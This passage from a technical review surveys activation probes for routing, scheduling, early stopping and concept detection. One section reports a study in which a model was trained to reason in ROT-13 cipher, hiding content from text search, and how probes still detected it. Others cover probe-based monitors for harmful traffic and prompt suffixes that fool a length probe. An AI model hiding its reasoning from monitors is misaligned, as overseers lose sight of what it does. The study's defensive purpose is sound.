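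Rhyming verse provides a stronger case for planning, at least in some models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the second line, and suppressing them led to a different line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for similar planning in open models. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, which on its own would have suggested that all three were planning. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet that used another rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of Gemma-3-27B's completions. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models took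 the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it.

Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary, unrhymed text. These probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. So a model's activations can contain a rough estimate of an answer's length but almost no information about which words it will contain.

Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their own results. Adding their probe's direction to the activations changes how much a model writes, but that doesn't show that the model uses the estimate without this intervention. "Estimate" describes what the length probes have found more accurately. To justify "plan" by Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, an experiment would have to show that lowering the estimate makes the model write a more compact explanation from the start, rather than merely stop sooner.

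## Allocating computation by internal estimates

A service that runs language models has to decide how much computation to use for each request. Before answering begins, an estimate of difficulty can help the service choose which model to use and how many answers to sample, and an estimate of length can help it choose which request to serve first. While the model is answering, new estimates can help the service decide when to stop. An estimate is worth using only if it leads to better decisions than a rule that needs less computation, and saves more computation than training the probe takes.

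### Choosing a model

Let $\hat p_i(x)$ be a probe's estimate of the chance that model $i$ answers question $x$ correctly, and let $c_i$ be that model's average cost, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues send each question to the model with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i(x) - \lambda c_i$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is traded for lower cost. Suppose a small model has an estimated success of 0.7 and a cost of 0.1, and a large one has 0.9 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they score 0.69 and 0.80, so the question goes to the large model. With $\lambda = 0.3$ they score 0.67 and 0.60, so it goes to the small one. The choice depends on the gap between the two success estimates, so a question that both models would probably fail also goes to the small model.

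The researchers tested this rule on five options: two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. For each option, the answer was the majority vote of five samples. The results on the 5,000 MATH test questions include the following.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
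| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of which options succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The paper's main routing result is that the router matches the high setting's 92 percent accuracy at about 70 percent lower cost. But the high setting is an expensive baseline, since always using medium effort saves 71 percent and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the router reached 91.7 percent for $10.35, which is 12 percent cheaper than medium effort, before counting the small cost of running each prompt through every model. The saving from the probes themselves is therefore closer to 10 percent than to 70. They also raise accuracy when cost is ignored, since the router with $\lambda = 0$ beat every single option. On GSM8K the router gave no benefit,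 since it got 94.5 percent right for $0.47 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone did the same for $0.43.

For AIME 2025, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router matched the high setting's accuracy of 93.3 percent at 37 percent lower cost, though the prices they give, $1.15 and $1.75, imply a saving of 34 percent. A larger problem is that the set has only 30 questions. High effort solved 28 of them and medium effort 25, and no other option solved a question that high effort missed. To match high effort, the router essentially had to send it the three questions that it solved and medium effort did not. The router sent high effort 16 questions, and a random choice of 16 would include all three about 14 percent of the time. The researchers also tried many values of $\lambda$, so the match could easily be luck.

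These costs leave out the answers needed to label the training questions. At the same prices, sampling five answers from all five options for the 7,500 training and validation questions in MATH would cost about $116. The router would save that much after roughly 21,000 questions compared with always using high effort, and after about 400,000 compared with always using medium effort.

### Why weak probes make weak routers

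Suppose half of a service's questions are easy enough for the small model and only the large model can solve the rest. If the small model costs 0.1 per question and the large model costs 1, a perfect router answers everything correctly at an average cost of 0.55. If the probe misclassifies a fifth of the questions in each half, the average cost stays at 0.55 but accuracy drops to 90 percent. If the probe's classifications are random, accuracy drops to 75 percent. Misclassified easy questions waste money on the large model, while misclassified hard ones get wrong answers from the small model. A probe that gave every question the same estimate would do less harm, because the rule would always choose the same model.

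Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the probes limits their router more than the routing rule does. The gap in the table between the router and perfect knowledge supports this, although no probe could close it completely. Perfect knowledge includes knowing which samples happened to come out right, and no probe can predict that from the prompt.

A router can choose among closed models by using the activations of a different, open model. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the activations of open models to predict which of 11 leading models would answer correctly. Their router was 10.9 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, compared with 8.3 points for the best router that used only the text. In a pool of nine models of mixed size, the gains were 1.2 and 1.1 points. Computing the activations added 0.76 percent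 to the cost in the first pool. The labels for that pool came from recorded benchmark results, but to get labels for the mixed pool, the researchers had to run all nine models on more than 14,000 questions.

Activations may help most on unfamiliar tasks. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) held out one family of tasks at a time and routed each question to a model based on the 100 most similar training questions. They scored routers by accuracy minus $\lambda$ times cost, averaged over 13 values of $\lambda$. Using an ordinary text encoder to measure similarity, the router scored 0.662 on one benchmark, the same as always using the best single model. Using activations from a Qwen model instead, it scored 0.701. On a second benchmark, the router scored 0.753 with the text encoder and 0.773 with the activations, compared with 0.758 for the best single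 model.

Another option is to let a model answer first and then check the result. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that activations at the end of an answer predict its correctness better than activations at the end of the prompt. However, generating an answer at every model size and keeping the one with the best estimate took twice as long as using the 27-billion-parameter model and scored about one point higher.

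### How many answers to sample

In self-consistency, a model samples many answers to one question and returns the most common one. This wastes computation on easy questions, where the samples nearly always agree. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use a probe to decide which questions need more than one sample, a method they call activation-informed self-consistency. They train the probe to separate the easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels from the hardest. If a question scores below the dataset's average difficulty, the model answers once. Otherwise it samples in small batches until at least half of the answers agree.

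With Gemma3-4B on 500 MATH problems, the method used 5.2 samples per question, 87 percent fewer than the fixed 40 of ordinary self-consistency. Its accuracy was 70.0 percent, compared with 67.6 for self-consistency, a difference of little more than one standard error. But a method that uses no difficulty estimate and stops once enough answers agree used only 10.6 samples, even though it required 95 percent agreement instead of 50. Some of the gap between 5.2 and 10.6 samples must come from this stricter threshold, and Yoon and colleagues don't report a test with the same threshold for both methods.

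Preparing the probe took only 145 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B, using the difficulty labels that MATH already has. But those labels describe difficulty for people, which is only a rough guide to where a given model fails. Also, because the threshold is the dataset's average, many questions get a single answer even when the whole set is hard, as on AIME.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, a paper from the EMNLP conference, train on the model's own results instead. They estimate a value $V(s_t)$, the expected quality of the finished answer given the model's state $s_t$ after $t$ tokens. Before the last token it satisfies

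$$V(s_t) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and at the last token it equals the answer's score. A small network learns to make its estimate at each token agree with its estimate at the next, so information about the outcome spreads back from the end of the answer to the prompt. At test time the network reads only $s_0$, before the model has written anything.

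Zhu and colleagues tested how well their difficulty estimate separated questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly in all three attempts from the rest. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 on GSM8K to 0.94 on MMBench, a set of questions about images. Agreement among ten sampled answers, the strongest baseline in most cases, scored 0.66 and 0.81 on the same sets. They then had the model generate one answer to each easy question and up to ten to each hard one. On three datasets with images, this was more accurate than the same scheme with other difficulty estimates, and it used fewer tokens than most of them or a similar number. Training on 400 questions took under two minutes, compared with five to ten minutes for baselines that fine-tune the model.

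Zhu and colleagues found that a network trained on Qwen's activations did no better than chance on Llama's, which have different coordinates, so each model needs its own network. This is compatible with Varshney and colleagues' success in predicting one model's results from another's activations, because they always read the same model's activations and trained on new labels.

The expected gain from another sample is a better guide to allocating computation than difficulty. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, and each sample is correct with probability $p$, then one more sample after the first $k$ adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the chance of success. A second sample adds 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. The hardest questions should therefore get few extra samples. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) assigns samples by their predicted gain and compares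 the result with an equal split of the same total, which is a fairer baseline than a fixed 40 samples for every question.

### When to stop reasoning

A reasoning model often continues reasoning after it has reached its answer. A probe applied to each new activation can end the reasoning early, and it takes less computation than prompting the model for provisional answers. The simplest baseline is a fixed token limit. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a linear probe saved 14.1 percent of tokens on 500 MATH problems, a fixed limit saved 13.7 percent, and a rule based on provisional answers saved 25.2 percent. On MMLU-Pro, the probe saved 18.9 percent and the fixed limit saved 31.1 percent.

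*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that using probes to decide when to stop reasoning worked better than cutting every chain of reasoning at a fixed percentage of its length. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks. They counted the tokens each method used for its own checks and found that no method was consistently best.

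Some reasoning never reaches an answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. The model was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on 43.5 percent of them. Only 11.5 percent of those attempts were correct, compared with 96.5 percent of the attempts that finished. The model always generated the most likely next token, a setting DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition, so the failure rate may be lower in normal use.

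They then ran the problems again and trained linear probes on activations from the first 50 to 300 tokens of reasoning. The baseline used seven surface features, including repetition and the entropy of the next token. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 and the baseline's from 0.53 to 0.60. The probes' average advantage of 0.035 was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Fitting such probes takes almost no computation, but the 200 labelled attempts contained about 1.4 million tokens.

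An AUROC of 0.61 is too low for deciding which attempts to cut off. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that stops half of the attempts that would not finish also stops about 35 percent of those that would, most of which would have given a correct answer.

The probe may also be detecting little more than difficulty. AIME problems tend to get harder from number 1 to number 15. In the first run, 41 of the 59 attempts at problems 11 to 15 didn't finish, compared with 46 of the other 141. Flagging every attempt at those later problems gives an AUROC of 0.66, higher than any of the probes. A service wouldn't know a problem's number, but a difficulty probe on the prompt might do as well before the reasoning starts.

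### The order of requests

Most serving systems handle requests in order of arrival, so a long answer can delay many short ones. If two requests that take 100 and 10 seconds to answer arrive together and the long one goes first, they finish after 100 and 110 seconds, an average of 105. If the short one goes first, they finish after 10 and 110 seconds, an average of 60. Serving the shortest job first requires an estimate of each answer's length, which probes can provide.

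In *Don't Stop Me Now*, Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024) built TRAIL, a scheduler that favours the requests closest to completion. After every token, a small network reads layer 11 of Llama 3 8B and estimates how many tokens remain. TRAIL can pause a long answer when a shorter request arrives, but only during roughly the first 80 percent of the answer's predicted length. The limit exists because a paused answer keeps its stored attention data in memory, and that data grows with every token.

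Average completion time was 1.66 to 2.01 times lower than with vLLM, a widely used serving system that takes requests in order of arrival. Only part of this reduction came from the probe, because the scheduler was already faster than vLLM when it used estimates from BERT, a small separate language model that reads only the prompt. Estimates from activations reduced the time further. The probe's average error in predicting length was 2.66 times lower than BERT's, but the probe made a new estimate at every token, while BERT made one and counted down from it. In the version of TRAIL that used the probe, BERT still supplied the first estimate for each request.

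The network adds about 0.03 percent to the model's computation. Training it took more than 7 million activations, all from one dataset of short instructions. Length labels need no grading, so a service could collect them from its ordinary traffic.

Later schedulers predict different quantities or use different inputs. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) replaces the single length estimate with a distribution, because the same prompt can produce a short answer or a very long one. Its scheduler moves requests with a substantial risk of a long answer back in the queue, and it cut the time per token by a factor of 2.31 compared with strong baselines. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) combines the activations of all prompt tokens, weighting them by entropy. *Clairvoyant* (2026) uses no activations and predicts length from 19 features of the prompt's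 wording in 0.029 milliseconds. A probe-based scheduler has to outperform this kind of baseline to justify access to the model's internals.

Users can also manipulate a length probe, because they write its input. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) searched for 20-token prompt endings that make TRAIL's probe underestimate the answer's length. The search requires access to the model and the probe. The endings lowered predicted lengths by up to 83.4 percent but shortened the actual answers much less, and the altered requests finished up to 1.53 times faster on average. Sorting the predictions into a few broad groups reduced both this advantage and the delays for other users, but made the ordering of requests less precise.

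## Whether a concept is present in a text

A probe for difficulty or length gives one number for a whole prompt. A concept, such as joy or the mention of a living room, is harder to detect from a single reading of the activations, because the evidence may be one phrase in a long text. Researchers therefore compute a score at every token and combine the scores into one answer.

### Scoring tokens and pooling the scores

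The score of concept $c$ at a token with activation $z$ is the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction $v_c$:

$$s_c(z) = \langle z, v_c \rangle$$

This is the weighted sum that a linear probe computes, without the constant. The direction can come from a difference of means or the weights of a logistic probe.

The last token's score is useful only if attention has carried the evidence to the end of the text. Averaging the scores dilutes a brief mention. Taking the highest score catches it but risks more false alarms, which are a serious problem for detectors in deployed systems. Suppose the scores for joy in a happy text are 0.1, 0.3, 4.0 and 0.2, and those in a neutral text are 1.2, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.4. The neutral text has the higher last score (1.4 against 0.2) and the higher average (1.25 against 1.15), so only the highest score (4.0 against 1.4) ranks the happy text first.

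Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared these rules on images and text. The results below are for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, with directions from linear classifiers. COCO is a set of photographs labelled with the objects in them, and GoEmotions, which the researchers augmented, is a set of online comments labelled with emotions. The measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that contain the concept) with recall $R$ (the share of items containing the concept that the rule flags):

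$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Rule | COCO | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Last token | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Special token that summarises the input | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Asking the model whether the concept is present | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Highest token | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The method with the highest score also scored highest on the other four datasets in this comparison, and it led its best rival by 6 to 14 points out of 100 across all six. Scores in different columns aren't comparable, because F1 has no fixed chance level. If a share $p$ of the items contain the concept, a rule that flags everything scores $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.18 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.67 when $p$ is 0.5. An F1 of 0.45 is also low in absolute terms, because with equal precision and recall, more than half of the flags would be wrong.

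The comparison puts the last token at a disadvantage. Every pooling rule uses scores along the concept's direction, whereas most studies that use the last token fit a new probe to that position. In an image, the last token may also be only one patch.

### Why the highest scores are the most reliable

Taking the maximum is an old rule, but Goldberg and colleagues offer a new explanation of why it works. They measured the share of tokens inside a labelled concept that scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from items without the concept. On OpenSurfaces, a set of photographs with labelled surfaces and materials, this share grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers at about 40 percent, so even at the best layer, most tokens inside the concept had scores much like those of tokens outside it.

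Most images that contained a concept still had at least one token above the 98th percentile of scores for tokens outside the concept. A detector needs a higher threshold, because 2 percent of outside tokens also exceed this one. If an image without the concept had 100 independent tokens, the chance of a false alarm would be 87 percent ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5 to 10 percent of scores inside the concept passed the threshold. The researchers call the tokens above the threshold SuperActivators. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car's mirror, the scores for "person" were fairly high over the dog, but only concepts that were present, such as "animal", had SuperActivators.

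The threshold doesn't need much tuning. A detector that always used the top 10 percent beat the strongest rival on seven of eight datasets. The SuperActivators also help locate a concept. Averaging their activations within an image and looking for regions that resembled this average produced maps that generally matched human labels better than maps based on the concept's general direction.

Some of the overlap between inside and outside scores probably comes from the labels. If an annotator marks "I am so happy for you" as joy, the word "for" counts as an inside token, although it doesn't express joy by itself. This could explain why many inside scores are low, but not why the highest ones pull further away in deeper layers.

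Goldberg and colleagues propose that attention widens the gaps. They consider an attention head that compares tokens by their concept scores and writes its output along the concept's direction. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ before the head acts, the new score is

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A high-scoring token attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a larger addition than a low-scoring token does.

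Suppose 97 tokens score 0, two score 1 and one scores 2, and both constants are 1. After one step the scores are 0.04, 1.18 and 2.75. The gap between the bottom and middle scores grows from 1 to 1.14, and the gap between the middle and top scores grows from 1 to 1.56. The top gap grows faster because most tokens score low and only a few score high. If the step repeats often enough, nearly all attention goes to the most extreme tokens. The high-scoring tokens then all receive about the same addition, so the relative differences between them shrink. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for this to happen.

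They found heads with the required alignment for every concept in every model they studied. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the alignment only requires two quantities to be positive, and about a quarter of random heads would meet that condition. Switching off the aligned heads was a better test, and it reduced the gap between the top scores and the rest more than switching off random heads did. The theory assumes the scores are already skewed, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explain where the skew comes from.

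### Sparse autoencoders

A concept direction requires labelled examples of a concept that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires neither. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions while using only a few of them at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

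$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $f(x)$, whose entries are called latents. The function $\sigma$ keeps them at or above zero and sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \beta\, S(f(x))$$

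where $S$ penalises codes with many active latents and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The public SAEs for Google's Gemma models have between about 16,000 and a million latents. To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher or another language model reads the texts in which it is active and writes a short description. The latent's value at each token can then serve as a concept score.

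The resulting list of concepts depends on the size of the SAE. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's solution, although "blue" and "square" are the simpler concepts.

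Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. One latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger SAEs also had latents for information that smaller ones missed altogether. They therefore advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

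An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so it can't add information to them, but it could still make a probe easier to fit. If a few latents correspond to the concept, a probe restricted to those latents is less likely to overfit than one that reads thousands of entries. The advantage should be greatest when labels are scarce or unreliable.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they fitted a logistic probe to the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. They then picked the method with the best validation score, once from five ordinary methods and once from those five plus an SAE probe. With plenty of balanced data from Gemma 2 9B, they picked an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and including it as an option made results slightly worse on average.

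Kantamneni and colleagues found similar results in harder conditions. When they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. They also tested label noise by flipping up to half of the training labels. Because validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no benefit.

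The tests on shifted data used eight tasks with altered test prompts, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression, and the descriptions of the latents partly explained why. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on the shifted prompts by 0.024.

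Most of these probes read only the last token, where a latent for something mentioned earlier may no longer be active. SAEs looked more promising with all tokens, but ordinary probes did about as well once the researchers improved them.

### Concept detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents, and GPT-4o mini wrote texts expressing each one. Every concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some negative test examples used a related word in a different sense, such as "bank" in a text about finance when the concept was about rivers. The average AUROC scores include the following.

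| Method | Uses labelled examples of the concept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | No | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | No | 0.695 |

The simplest probe did as well as any method, and the SAE latents did badly even though the concepts came from the latents' own descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to find the best latent, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs usually had a latent that tracked the concept fairly well, but it often wasn't the one whose description matched the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result, since automatic descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss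 more abstract patterns.

A method using only word counts scored 0.914, so the benchmark is only a weak test of what activations contribute. Wu and colleagues say that this method exploits statistical biases in text written by a language model. A writer told to include a concept will often mention it by name, which may happen less often in real documents.

The paper also describes pooling inconsistently, as taking the highest token score in its method section and the average in its results section. The choice could affect the comparison, because a latent is zero at most tokens while a probe gives every token some score. A later paper, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), disputes AxBench's conclusion that SAEs are worse than simple baselines at changing a model's behaviour, which is a separate question from detection.

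### Finding concepts that nobody looked for

Both tests start from a concept that somebody has already named and labelled, which gives probes the advantage. An SAE can suggest concepts that a researcher would not have thought to label. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, mention using SAEs this way to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model trained on epigenetic data. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, the researcher can collect labelled examples and train an ordinary probe for it.

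However, a readable latent does not prove that the model learned the concept. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and probes can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Language has structure of its own, and even a random network preserves some of it in its activations. Running the same SAE procedure on an untrained copy of the model would show how many of the latents depend on training.

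### Directions and curved surfaces

Concept scores assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. This assumption works for a yes-or-no concept but can fail for one with many values. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one such concept and looked at the main directions of variation in the activations at layer 19. The activations for days of the week formed a ring, and those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around it.

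If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a direction pointing at Wednesday gives Wednesday a score of 1 and Tuesday and Thursday 0.62 each. A threshold of 0.8 therefore detects Wednesday without error. But Tuesday and Thursday get the same score, and identifying every day from its position takes two directions. The seven positions average to the centre of the circle, so a linear probe can detect whether a text mentions any day only if all the days also share some direction that separates them from other words.

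To test whether the model uses these positions, the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, which is evidence that the positions affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the curve itself matters, because a network's outputs change smoothly along any short path through its activations.

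SAEs tend to split such surfaces among several latents. Each latent responds to part of the range, such as a few neighbouring temperatures, and several latents overlap in some places. Someone reading the latents one at a time could easily miss that together they represent temperature. Bhalla and colleagues recover the larger structure by searching for groups of latents that are active together either more often or less often than chance would predict.

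### Single neurons

Neurons are another possible unit. In this debate, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues' study of ambiguity uses the word for a single entry of the residual stream. Each MLP neuron computes a number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Researchers largely stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to separate those concepts.

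*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

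Cammarata attributes many of the odd combinations to neurons detecting more things as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, similarly explains the cat and car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The 90 percent figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and advises against relying on the exact number. *Media Monitor* also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford, who helped create AxBench, considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings is understood.

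Goodfire's technical follow-up to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one Qwen model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token raised prediction loss by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed for the same increase in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but their number grew about twentyfold. Explaining what a larger model does at one token may therefore involve more neurons, even if each is easy to describe.

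Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promoted the word "John" for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name, but the neuron's role was obvious from its output.

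For detection, it matters more that a concept has its own neuron than that each neuron has a single clear meaning. Even when neurons have clear meanings, a broad concept such as harmful text may be split among many of them, each covering a small part. *Part 2* of the same work (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons chosen without labelled examples as detectors of harmful text. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Labelled examples also made for better detectors in AxBench.

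### Concepts in encoded text

Word counts do almost as well as probes on AxBench because the texts tend to use words associated with the concept. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) studied reasoning in which the usual words never appear. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, while still answering in English. They then gave it 50 questions about state capitals. One question was about the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born. To answer, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California, and it writes her name as "Fnyyl Evqr" in its reasoning.

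Fang and Marks computed a direction for Sally Ride by giving the model her name in ordinary English after an empty reasoning section, taking the activation at the last token, and subtracting activations for random words. They then measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between this direction and the activation at each token of the encoded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the encoded text discussed the concept. The peak was most distinct from a random control at around layer 20 and became gradually less distinct in later layers.

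The reasoning names the concept only in cipher, so a search for "Sally Ride" would find nothing and word counts learned from English text would be useless. The direction still detects the concept because the model's activations for the encoded name resemble those for the English one. This rules out English spelling as the source of the signal. Civelli and colleagues similarly found that difficulty probes carry over between languages.

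It's less clear how specific the direction is. Subtracting random words leaves in whatever people's names have in common, so some of the peak could be a response to any person's name. Scoring the same tokens with a direction for another astronaut would be a stricter test.

The training method also made the task easier. Fang and Marks converted the model's own English reasoning to ROT-13, then made a limited adjustment to the weights so that the model would write the converted text. The easiest way for the model to learn this may have been to keep reasoning in English internally and apply the cipher near the end. Fang and Marks caution that if a model developed its own code during reinforcement learning, its activations might be less like those for English, in which case a direction built from an English name could miss the concept.

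## Detecting rare content in live traffic

A company that serves a language model can compute concept scores on every conversation, for example to find requests for help with a cyberattack. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the text. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. A probe instead reuses activations the main model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation.

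### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations contain a request for help with an attack. A detector catches 90 percent of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, meaning that it also flags 1 percent of the harmless conversations. It flags 90 true cases and 9,999 false ones, so under 1 percent of its alarms are right. If $\pi$ is the share of true cases in the traffic, $R$ the share of them that the detector catches and $F$ its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

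$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If the detector still caught 90 percent of true cases, $F$ would have to fall to about 0.009 percent for half of its alarms to be correct.

AUROC is a poor measure of performance at such low rates. It is the area under the curve of $R$ against $F$ as $F$ runs from 0 to 1, so false-alarm rates below 1 percent contribute at most 0.01 to it. A probe that ranks 1 percent of harmless conversations above every true case and the other 99 percent below has an AUROC of 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch one true case also flags 9,999 harmless conversations.

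### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the high-stakes and low-stakes training examples, and the researchers removed those whose label was too easy to guess from individual words. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records and conversations in which a model uses tools.

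They chose an attention probe, which averages token scores using learned weights. Its mean AUROC was above 0.95 on development data from four of the outside datasets. On test data from all six, it did about as well as fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, however, the best probe detected only 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. In the example above, that probe would find 43 of the 100 true cases among more than 10,000 alarms.

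Results on live traffic could be worse, because McKenzie and colleagues discarded texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. But as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

### Cascades

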